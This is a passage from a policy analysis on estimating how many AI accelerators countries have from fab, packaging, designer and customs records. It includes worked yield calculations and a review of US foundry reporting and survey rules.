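| Speed relative to an H100 | 2.3 | 2.3–2.53 | 440,000–484,000 | 44,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 62 | 61–64 | 433,000–454,000 | 21,000 |
| Packaging yield, mature process | 95% | 95–99% | 440,000–459,000 | 19,000 |

Both packaging ranges come from Epoch AI. The wide range is for the B200, which uses CoWoS-L, a newer form of CoWoS. The narrow one is for the older CoWoS-S, which the H100 uses. According to Epoch AI's later methodology, a mask change had fixed the early problems with CoWoS-L by late 2024, and its yields improved during 2025. The wide range is therefore probably too pessimistic for chips packaged today.

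The range for speed reflects how the chips are sold, which the fab's records cannot show. Nvidia rates the B200 about 10 per cent faster as part of a GB200 system, which combines GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs, than when sold on its own, according to Epoch AI. A designer could tell the government how many dies went into each version, though perhaps only after selling them.

Uncertainty about dies per wafer barely matters, and the fab knows the exact number because it prints the pattern. The table omits the number of compute dies per accelerator because the designer can declare it, but a mistake in that number would halve or double the total, as happened with the two counts of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

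Epoch AI handles several uncertain inputs at once with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its range many times over and looks at the spread of the results. It gives each input a triangular distribution, where values near the central estimate are the most likely. If the example's inputs follow distributions of this kind and vary independently, die yield causes about two-thirds of the variance in the number of accelerators when the packaging process is new, and nearly all of it when the process is mature. (For packaging, this takes the middle of each range as the most likely value.)

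Better information about die yield would therefore improve the estimate more than better information about any other term in the formula. If the test results showed a die yield between 63 and 67 per cent, the total would lie between 186,000 and 197,000 accelerators, about 3 per cent either side of the central estimate.

### Why wafer totals by process are not enough

The example so far assumes that the fab reports each product separately. If the fab reported only site totals by process, the government would have to guess the AI share of the wafers. That share is small enough that a modest mistake could have a large effect on the resulting estimate.

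Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers of AI chips used about 10 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers, up from 7.1 per cent in 2024, but about 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity and about 90 per cent of HBM by value. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put their share of logic wafers at about 12 per cent.

The two figures for logic differ mainly because Epoch AI divided by different totals. Its estimates of how many wafers the four companies used are similar. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed that fabs finish a die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, so it compared the chips with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers it counted between roughly September 2024 and August 2025. Twelve per cent of that is between 384,000 and 420,000 wafers. In the later version, it assumed a lag of 10 weeks and estimated each quarter separately. The figures for 2025 add up to about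 3.8 million wafers, and 10 per cent of that is about 383,000.

A foundry's records would settle that second question. At present, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. In each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's figure was 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's, perhaps because the average price was higher than Epoch AI assumed.

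The total does not show who used the wafers. Epoch AI thinks that Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers together. It lists Apple and Qualcomm among the likely users of the wafers it could not attribute to those four companies, but this remainder can also include wafers used by AI chip designers it does not track, unused capacity, and errors in its own estimates. Epoch AI does not track the AI chips of Meta, Microsoft or Tesla, so the share for all AI accelerators must be somewhat higher than 10 per cent.

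If a fab finishes 100,000 advanced wafers and 10 per cent of them are for AI accelerators like the one in the example, they yield the same 191,000 accelerators as before. Raising or lowering the assumed share by one percentage point adds or removes 1,000 wafers, which is about 19,000 accelerators or 44,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate would be 136,000 accelerators with the 2024 share of 7.1 per cent, and 230,000 with the 12 per cent from Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

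The general rule is simple:

relative error in compute = error in the AI share ÷ the AI share

When the share is 10 per cent, an error of two percentage points changes the estimate by 20 per cent. For CoWoS, where the share is 87 per cent, the same error would change it by only about 2 per cent. In 2025, one percentage point of the world's logic wafers would have been enough to make about 730,000 of the example's accelerators, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

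Counting at the packaging line has another advantage, which is that the calculation does not need the die yield:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Only good dies reach the packaging line, so the largest source of error in the table disappears. Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from the area of the compute dies and memory stacks, treating each stack as an 11 by 11 millimetre square. If the example's accelerator has eight stacks, its parts cover 2,568 mm², and the dies-per-wafer formula gives at most about 13 packages per wafer. The 10,000 logic wafers would then need at least 15,500 packaging wafers.

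### How quickly the AI share is changing

The AI share is changing too fast for a government to measure it once and keep using the same figure. Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, according to the November 2026 version of its *AI chip components documentation*. Since then the main families of AI accelerators have been moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In the SemiAnalysis analysis *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect AI to take just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

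These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 per cent, because they cover only the 3-nanometre process and include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators. But they suggest that applying the 2025 share to a 3-nanometre fab in 2026 could produce a severalfold error. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, so an error of that size would involve a great deal of compute.

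An error of one or two percentage points in the AI share will matter less as the share rises. At a share of 60 per cent, an error of two points would change the answer by only about 3 per cent. The definition of "AI" would then matter more, because a wafer of server processors adds nothing to a total in H100-equivalents. The share may change again as phones and AI chips move to the next process. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's leading-edge production will fall from almost all at 3 nanometres to less than half at 2 nanometres.

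A worldwide share is a poor guide to what a single fab makes. Foundries decide which plant makes which product, so a country's only advanced fab could make nothing but phone chips this year and mostly accelerators the next.

Even a correct AI share would not be enough to work out how many chips were made, because AI accelerators differ in how much silicon they need. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC gave AI companies a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers it was due to start for smartphones in 2026, those wafers would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, compared with 19 chips per wafer in the worked example. The Rubin figure may be so low because Rubin servers also need 3-nanometre wafers for their other processors and networking chips.

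### What product-level reporting removes

A report by product identifier replaces the guess about the AI share with a count. For the fab with 100,000 wafers, the improvement looks like this:

| What the government knows | What it has to assume | Accelerators | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wafers by process | AI share of 7.1–12%; die yield of 50–85% | 105,000–300,000 | 2.9 |
| Wafers by product | Die yield of 50–85% | 147,000–250,000 | 1.7 |
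| Wafers by product, with die test results | Die yield of 63–67% | 186,000–197,000 | 1.06 |

The first row understates the uncertainty of estimates based on process totals, because it assumes that the government knows what kind of accelerator the fab makes and that the fab's AI share is close to the world's. All three rows fix the packaging yield at 95 per cent. If the packaging process were new, its yield would add more uncertainty to the last row than the die yield does, and the government would need the packager's results too.

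The range in the second row is about as wide as Epoch AI's estimates from sales data, most of which span a factor of about two. Product-level wafer counts alone would therefore be little more precise than what outsiders can already work out from company accounts, at least for a large American designer. They would be more useful for a designer that publishes nothing about its sales. Adding die test results improves precision much more, so a reporting rule that omitted them would lose most of the benefit.

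## How much of a country's AI compute its own fabs can account for

With product-level reports and die test results, a government could estimate to within a few per cent how many accelerators its fabs' wafers will yield. But a country's compute also depends on the chips it imports and exports. The United States installs more AI chips than any other country and makes few of them, so imports account for far more of its compute than its own fabs do.

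The stock equation adds domestic production and imports to the opening stock, then subtracts exports and retirements. A government that wants to know how much compute is running also has to subtract the chips still waiting in warehouses, server factories and unfinished data centres:

installed compute = closing stock − inventories

Different companies hold the figures for each term, and fabs hold few of them.

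| Term | Who has the best records | What fab records add |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Data-centre operators | Old production logs, if the fab kept them |
| Domestic production | Fabs and packagers | Wafers and sometimes good dies |
| Imports | Customs; chip designers | Nothing |
| Exports | Customs; chip designers | Wafers shipped abroad |
| Retirements | Data-centre operators | Nothing |
| Inventories | Chip designers, server makers, cloud companies | Wafers still in the line |

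Chip retirements are the easiest term to leave out for now. Epoch AI omits them from its totals because sales are growing so fast that old chips make up little of the stock. Imports are the largest term for nearly every country that uses a lot of AI compute.

### What American fabs make

The clearest American source of AI accelerator dies is TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which began production in late 2024 and runs 4- and 5-nanometre processes. By December 2025 it was making some of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, according to TrendForce (2025), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes the fab's early output as mainly AMD processor dies and Apple phone chips of around 100 mm², while Nvidia's GPUs of nearly 800 mm² were being made in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

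Public figures for the fab's size are poor. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* gives about 10,000 wafer starts a month in January 2025 and lists an iPhone chip, a smartwatch chip and a PC processor among the products. TSMC says only that the whole site produces "tens of thousands" of wafers per month.

Apple's share gives another way to judge the fab's size. At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Apple's Tim Cook said that the number of Apple chips made there would pass 100 million by the end of the year, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. (TSMC has since confirmed that its planned total is still $265 billion, as Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports.) The headline of AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) treats the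 number as one year's supply. About 614 dies of 100 mm² fit on a wafer, and if 90 per cent of them work, that leaves about 550:

100,000,000 chips ÷ 550 ≈ 182,000 wafers, or about 15,000 a month

That is more than the whole fab had capacity for in January 2025. Either the fab has expanded a lot, or many of the chips are small watch chips, or Cook was counting everything since 2024. If the total covers two years, Apple needs only about 7,500 wafers a month.

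AMD's work in Arizona seems to be mostly on server processors, which do not count as AI compute. AMD (2026) reports that it has validated its fifth-generation EPYC processors at the fab and plans to make the sixth generation in the state on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. No Arizona fab is ready for that process yet.

Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can process about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first fab there, according to TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025). It runs Intel's most advanced process, 18A, whose first products were Intel's own laptop and server processors. Site totals would therefore include many leading-edge American wafers, few or none of which would carry AI accelerators.

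Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, could eventually matter more. Tesla chose the plant in 2025 to make a chip called AI6, mainly for cars and robots, but Samsung does not seem to have published how many wafers the plant starts.

TSMC's later plants will change the picture, though slowly:

| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 and 5 nm | In production |
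| Second fab | 3 nm | Built, with production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 and 1.6 nm | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer, probably | Early site work |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer, probably | Ground broken in December 2026; no public production date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Ground broken; due before 2029 |

Zhang (张) gives the date for the second fab in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, and also reports that TSMC had brought production forward and was studying sites in Texas. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) gives the equipment date for the third fab. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) covers the newest fab.

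### The domestic share of new American compute

Nobody seems to publish the share of American AI chips that began as American wafers, but it is possible to make a rough estimate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for all AI compute sold worldwide, apparently through about the end of 2025. Two-thirds of that, or about 13.3 million, was sold in 2025. If sales grew 2.5 times again in 2026, they would reach about 33 million that year, and a 72 per cent American share would be 24 million.

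For the American fabs, suppose that TSMC's first plant finishes 20,000 wafers a month, and that Intel and Samsung make no data-centre accelerators. The accelerator in the earlier worked example yields about 44 H100-equivalents per wafer. The result then depends on how many of the 20,000 wafers carry AI dies:

| AI wafers a month | H100-equivalents a year | Share of new American compute |
|---|---|---|
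| 1,000 | 530,000 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 million | 4% |
| 5,000 | 2.6 million | 11% |
| 12,500 | 6.6 million | 28% |

Two thousand wafers would be 10 per cent of the fab's output, the same as AI's share of leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2025. Five thousand would remain if Apple took 15,000. The last row is based on Apple taking only 7,500 and all the other wafers being for AI. That cannot be right, because AMD also makes processors there.

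About 4 per cent is probably a reasonable guess for the Arizona fab's share of the AI compute added in the United States in 2026, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Each 1,000 AI wafers a month beyond the assumed output would add about two percentage points. The fab's share of the whole American stock must be lower, about 3 per cent on the same assumptions, because it made hardly any AI chips before 2026.

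The domestic share should rise in the 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects about 30 per cent of the company's 2-nanometre and newer capacity to be in Arizona once the site is complete. If AI chips made up the same share of wafers there as in Taiwan, and the United States still installed 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, Arizona could supply at most 30 ÷ 72, or about 42 per cent, of what the country installs. The final share could be higher, because Wei gave that figure before TSMC enlarged its plans in July 2026. Even so, a complete set of American fab records would probably leave out more than half of new American compute.

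### Wafers that leave and come back

In 2025 TSMC's Arizona fab was sending its wafers to Taiwan to be diced, tested and packaged into accelerators, according to TechPowerUp. TSMC broke ground on its first advanced packaging plant in Phoenix in the spring of 2026 and wants to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until the plant opens, the fab's Blackwell dies have to go abroad for packaging unless another company can package them in the United States.

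This makes it easy to count the same chips twice. Suppose Arizona finishes 24,000 AI wafers in a year, enough for 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The fab reports them as domestic production. Some months later, customs officers see the finished accelerators arrive, usually inside servers from Taiwan or Mexico, and record them as imports. Adding the two figures gives 2.2 million. To correct this, the account has to treat the outgoing wafers as exports:

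1.1 million produced − 1.1 million exported as wafers + 1.1 million imported as accelerators = 1.1 million

While packaging stays abroad, production and exports cancel out in the estimate of American compute, whatever their size. If a fab overstated its AI wafers by 20 per cent, both figures would be 20 per cent too high and the estimated stock would not change. Fab records therefore have no effect on the estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well the government measures imports.

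The government could also define domestic production as finished accelerators. American production would then be close to zero today, though the country's stock of AI compute would be the same. Counting at the wafer stage shows how much of that compute began in American fabs, which is useful for industrial policy. But dies from Arizona may share a packaging line with dies from Tainan, and American officials would need TSMC's lot records from Taiwan to trace them through it.

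American import data may improve because of a tariff. Electronics360 reports that the United States is imposing a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Because the tariff applies to particular models, customs officers have a reason to record the model. They would still have to convert server counts into chip counts, because a single line on a customs form could cover a rack with 72 GPUs.

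Local packaging would fix only part of the problem. An accelerator packaged in Phoenix might still go to Mexico for assembly into a server and then return. Fab and packaging records would show that the chip had been in the country, but only customs or the server maker could show that it came back.

### Taiwan, China and countries with older fabs

Taiwan makes far more AI compute than it installs. More than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity is on the island, according to Patel and colleagues. In addition to its 3-nanometre lines, the company was heading for a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nanometres in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Taiwan will probably keep most of this work for years, as Zhang reports that TSMC plans another 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there, compared with five or six overseas.

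A Taiwanese reporting rule would therefore cover most of the world's new AI compute, and the packaging lines too, but it would be much less useful for measuring Taiwan's own stock. Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan made 33 million H100-equivalents in a year and kept 1 per cent of them, or 330,000. That number would be calculated by subtracting exports from production. A 3 per cent error in production, about the best that wafer counts with die test results can achieve, would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount Taiwan kept. Asking Taiwan's data-centre operators what they have would be easier and more accurate.

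China is somewhere in between. ChinaTalk estimates how much compute Chinese companies can use by adding up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

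A stock defined by territory excludes remote access, which leaves a total of about 1.8 million. Half of that is Chinese-made, so Chinese fab records could in principle account for about half of the AI compute in the country. The real proportion is probably lower, because the estimate seems to sort chips by who designed them, and some Chinese designers have had dies made abroad, as Huawei reportedly did at TSMC through an intermediary.

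Smuggling is harder to measure. After news broke of a scheme by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese fab records could not have included any of these chips, because their wafers came from Taiwan.

In most other countries, fab records would account for almost no AI compute. TSMC's first fab in Japan makes 28- and 16-nanometre chips for products such as image sensors and cars, and its German plant will use similar processes. This may change for Japan in 2028, when TSMC expects to start 3-nanometre production at its second fab there, according to Focus Taiwan. Until then, neither country could use its fabs' reports to work out how many accelerators it had bought.

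### Lags and inventories

Even in a country that made, packaged and installed all its own chips, wafer counts would include chips not yet in use. Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between a finished wafer and a sale, so it assigns 77 per cent of the logic wafers behind a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and 23 per cent to the quarter of the sale.

In a stable industry, this delay would hardly matter, because the chips entering the pipeline would match those leaving it. But sales of AI compute are growing about 2.5 times a year, so the wafers finished today represent more compute than the chips sold today:

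ratio of wafers finished to chips sold = 2.5^(lag in years)

With a lag of ten weeks, a government that counted finished wafers as accelerators would overstate the current flow of accelerators by 19 per cent. Over Epoch AI's range of eight to fourteen weeks, the overstatement would be 15 to 28 per cent. Counting wafer starts would overstate the flow more, by 58 per cent if a wafer takes half a year to go from its first step to a working accelerator. The government would need to adjust either count for the lag before using it in an account.

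Inventories are harder to correct for because they do not follow a schedule. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and probably meant to sell them in China once exports were approved. At about 38 working chips per wafer, they took about 18,000 wafers to make. Because the fab had already finished its work on these chips, its records would have shown nothing unusual.

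The stockpile came to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly 40 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute in China. That estimate excludes pending H200 orders. A single export licensing decision could therefore have moved a large amount of compute from one country's account to another's without any change in production.

Company accounts show only roughly how large such stockpiles are. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and estimates their number by dividing the value of that share by the production cost per chip. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. If three-quarters of that value were B200s, which Epoch AI thinks cost roughly $6,400 each to produce, it would represent about a million GPUs. The real number depends on the mix of models, which Nvidia does not publish. The balance sheet also shows who owns the chips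 but not where they are, and a national account has to count chips by location.

### What outsiders can already estimate

A reporting rule is worth having only if it improves on what people can work out without one. The best public estimates of AI chip sales start from money. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, uses comments from earnings calls to divide it among chip generations, and then divides each part by an estimated average price. Its estimate for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, works roughly like this:

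$126 billion of revenue ÷ about $30,000 per chip ≈ 4.2 million chips

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2024, partly because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers. It also has to guess how the revenue splits between chip generations.

Nvidia's own disclosures suggest that the method estimates the total number of chips well, but the number of each type less accurately. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was about 15 per cent too low, while its Hopper estimate was too high, at 4.3 million chips against Nvidia's reported 4 million. These errors partly cancelled, so the combined total was only 2 per cent below Nvidia's. The shortfall in compute was larger, at about 7 per cent, because each Blackwell chip provides more compute than a Hopper chip.

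Chip numbers for other designers are harder to estimate. The estimate for Google's TPU starts from Broadcom's comments about its AI revenue and also requires a production cost and a profit margin. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's Trainium chips rely on indirect evidence, and it has the least confidence in them. Its totals cover chips delivered to customers, some of which may not be installed yet.

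Outsiders also seem able to estimate total wafer production fairly well, since Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers agree closely. But both counts cover TSMC as a whole and don't break production down by country, so a mandatory report from the Arizona fab would provide a missing figure even if it gave only site totals.

A fab's report would also include production losses that capacity-based estimates miss. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at a gas supplier that sent impure gas into the Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit reportedly fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. An analyst who assumed steady production would have overstated output that quarter, but the fab's operator knew exactly how many wafers had been scrapped.

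Public information about AI compute is weakest on who owns it, and fab reports would help little because they track wafers only as far as the packager. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million units to an owner. (Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think some of the 4.5 million could be in hidden facilities.

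### Asking the designers instead

For the United States, reports from chip designers would cover much more AI compute than reports from fabs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American companies, and their chips make up nearly all the AI compute in the country. A reporting rule for designers would cover those chips even when TSMC made them in Taiwan, whereas a rule for American fabs would cover perhaps 4 per cent of the country's AI compute.

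Chip designers also have better data than fabs. Nvidia knows how many units of each model it has sold and how many it has in stock, so nobody has to estimate die yield or packaging yield. It also knows which company bought each batch.

The cost should be modest, because these companies already need the data to bill customers and prepare their accounts. Nvidia has voluntarily disclosed totals for two generations. According to Epoch AI, Cambricon, a Chinese designer, went further in its 2025 annual report by giving the number of units it produced and sold. Under an American rule, the main extra work would be splitting sales by model and destination. The rule would also have to specify who reports chips that involve two companies, so that Google and Broadcom don't both report the same TPUs or both omit them.

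Chips are hard to trace to their final destination because Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to server makers, which then ship the finished servers elsewhere. To find out where the compute ends up, the government would also need reports from server makers or cloud companies. ChinaTalk argues for similar measures, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers and create a way to make Nvidia tell the government who is using its chips in Southeast Asian data centres owned by companies based outside the United States.

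Designer reports also depend on the designer's honesty. Fab records come from a different company, so they could expose a designer that reported 500,000 accelerators after buying enough wafers for a million. This may be the best reason for the United States to collect fab records before its packaging plants open. But the check would work only for chips made in the United States, and the records that could confirm Nvidia's figures for nearly all of its production are in Taiwan.

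Taiwan should probably start with reports from its fabs and packagers. It has little authority over American designers, but it can regulate TSMC, which makes nearly all their chips. China could use reports from both manufacturers and designers, since Huawei and its main domestic suppliers are under the same government. A country with no leading-edge fab and no major designer would have to rely on customs data and its own data-centre operators.

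## Reporting rules chipmakers already face

American export rules already require foundries to report every quarter which advanced AI chips they sold and how many. But the requirement covers only designers that the government has not fully vetted, which excludes Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, and so nearly all the AI compute in the United States. The government also has a separate power to send compulsory surveys, which could reach every American fab, but the last big chip survey covered capacity rather than production. The United States could probably use these two powers to get product-level fab reports without a new statute.

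These are the duties that come closest to a compute account:

| Duty | Who reports | To whom and how often | Most relevant fields | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foundry rule | Foundries, on some designers | Commerce Department, quarterly | Designer, product, model, quantity sold | $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation |
| US industrial-base surveys | Companies that Commerce selects | Commerce Department, when it asks | Capacity of each plant; broad product types | $10,000 and one year in prison |
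| CHIPS Act awards | Subsidised chipmakers | Commerce Department, as the contract requires | Construction milestones; expansion plans in China | Repayment of the award |
| EU Chips Act | Companies in the chip supply chain | European Commission, only in a declared crisis | Production capacity | €300,000 |
| Japan's production survey | Factories | Economy ministry, monthly | Output, shipments and stocks by type of chip | ¥500,000 |

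### What foundries report about chip designers

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, requires the quarterly reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule because foundries often can't tell how fast the chips they make will be. A customer may understate a chip's performance, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file. Earlier guidance treated it as a warning sign if a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something faster.

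The rule created the presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled. Foundries and packagers can set this presumption aside if BIS trusts the designer. The 2025 rule also let them do so if a trusted packager confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its dies (an H100 has 80 billion). BIS chose measures that a foundry can verify. The foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can check the transistor count with the packager.

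BIS trusts two categories of designers. "Approved" designers are on a published list, which began with 33 companies. "Authorised" designers are not on the list but are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves.

Foundries report only on the authorised designers. They give BIS each designer's name, address and contact, along with the name, model number (if known) and quantity of each controlled product sold that quarter. They also attach a vetting form that covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination. The latest report, for August to October 2026, was due on 30 November.

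The report BIS requires from foundries is already close to the product-level report a compute account needs. BIS put the duty on foundries because few companies can make these chips, and those companies can help verify what a much larger number of designers and packagers say. Both reasons would also apply to a compute account.

The reports are of little use for counting compute mainly because of the approved list, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. An official with every report that BIS has received might learn a fair amount about smaller designers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but the reports would cover almost none of the chips in American data centres.

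The required fields are also inadequate. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no unit for the quantity sold, which might be wafers, dies or finished packages, and does not list wafer starts, scrap or test results among the fields. The reporting requirement covers only chips made to another company's design, so Intel does not have to report the processors it designs for itself.

A less obvious gap will open as the American supply chain grows, because the reports cover exports and transfers abroad but not sales within the United States. When TSMC sends wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, it exports them. Once it can package them in Phoenix, an American customer could receive the finished chips without an export, and the rule would not cover them.

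### Whether the foundry rule still applies

For a while it was unclear how much of the foundry rule BIS meant to enforce. The Biden administration designed it to work alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls on AI chips, according to the think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the broader rule. The announcement left doubt about whether foundries such as TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers without the required checks, so the chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to clarify that the foundry rule remained in effect.

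The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the foundry provisions twice in 2026, so it evidently regards them as in force. The first change, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved an important date for authorized IC designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. The second change was the November rule on remote access.

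After 31 December, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after it applies. A designer that applies on the last day would lose its authorised status around the end of June 2027. If BIS has approved it by then, the foundry no longer has to report its purchases; otherwise, the foundry has to use another exception or apply for a licence. The quarterly reports will therefore probably cover fewer and fewer chips during 2027, unless BIS moves the date again.

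### Compulsory industry surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also order companies to answer questions under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industries that support national defence. BIS explained in a 2015 rule that its surveys may collect detailed information about the health and competitiveness of the country's industrial base. A company can't refuse on confidentiality grounds, although the law restricts what the government may disclose. Commerce's 2021 request for chip supply data was much weaker because answering was voluntary.

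The most relevant survey went out in November 2022. Holland & Knight (2022), a law firm, described it as a one-time mandatory collection from companies that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States. The form, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, asks for the capacity of each facility in 2022 and its expected capacity in 2027. The default unit is wafer starts per week in 200-millimetre equivalents, so a fab able to process 20,000 300-millimetre wafers a month (45,000 equivalents) would enter about

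45,000 × 12 ÷ 52 ≈ 10,400

This is a capacity figure of the kind the OECD uses, with the same limits.

In a different part of the form, companies report on their products, but for the whole company or division rather than a single fab. They give each product category's share of their production by revenue, with all logic chips in one category, and the range of process nodes they use. In each category, they can name up to three main product types from a list with entries as broad as special-purpose logic for computers. Companies also report the share of revenue that comes from chips for servers and rate their confidence in their estimates on a scale from 1 to 5.

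The table of facilities has no column for process node, so when a company had several fabs, BIS could not tell from the table which one ran which process. The survey therefore provided less detail than site totals by process node, the simplest of the three levels of report described earlier, and no data for calculating compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could have asked for much more. It estimated that the form would take an average of 14 hours to complete, which is very little for a company that runs a leading-edge fab. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, organisations supporting chip design also had to answer, so the same power could reach Nvidia as well as TSMC's Arizona subsidiary.

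The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished its initial report in December 2023, according to its *BIS Microelectronics Assessments* page. It then announced a second assessment, on the use of older types of chips made in China. Surveys have since continued on other subjects. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America.

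As of 5 December 2026, the survey power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act has less than a week left. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends the act only to 11 December. The law took effect at the start of September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provisions of the 1950 act that never expire, and section 705 is not among them.

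The Defense Production Act seems unlikely to lapse for long. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, although it let the act lapse in October and November 2025. A pending bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A quarterly report that depended on this power would face the same renewal deadlines.

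### Subsidies, statistics and tariffs

Chipmakers also report to the American government in return for funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds new fabs through individual contracts, and the Commerce Department pays in stages as companies reach agreed milestones. The department therefore needs to know how far along construction is and whether a plant is operating, but not which customers' chips the plant makes. Few details of these contracts are public, and some contracts may include production figures.

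One part of the subsidy rules does use wafer counts. For ten years, recipients must not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern, and they must notify Commerce of plans that might break this condition. A company that breaks it may have to repay its whole award. Commerce's regulations apply the condition by measuring a fab's capacity in wafer starts, but this is again a measure of capacity, and the condition concerns fabs abroad.

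The Census Bureau's quarterly survey of plant capacity is even less useful for counting AI compute. The bureau asks a sample of factories for the dollar value of what they produced and of what they could have produced at full capacity, so a fab can answer in full without naming the chips it makes. Taking part appears to be voluntary, and census law allows the bureau to use individual answers only for statistics.

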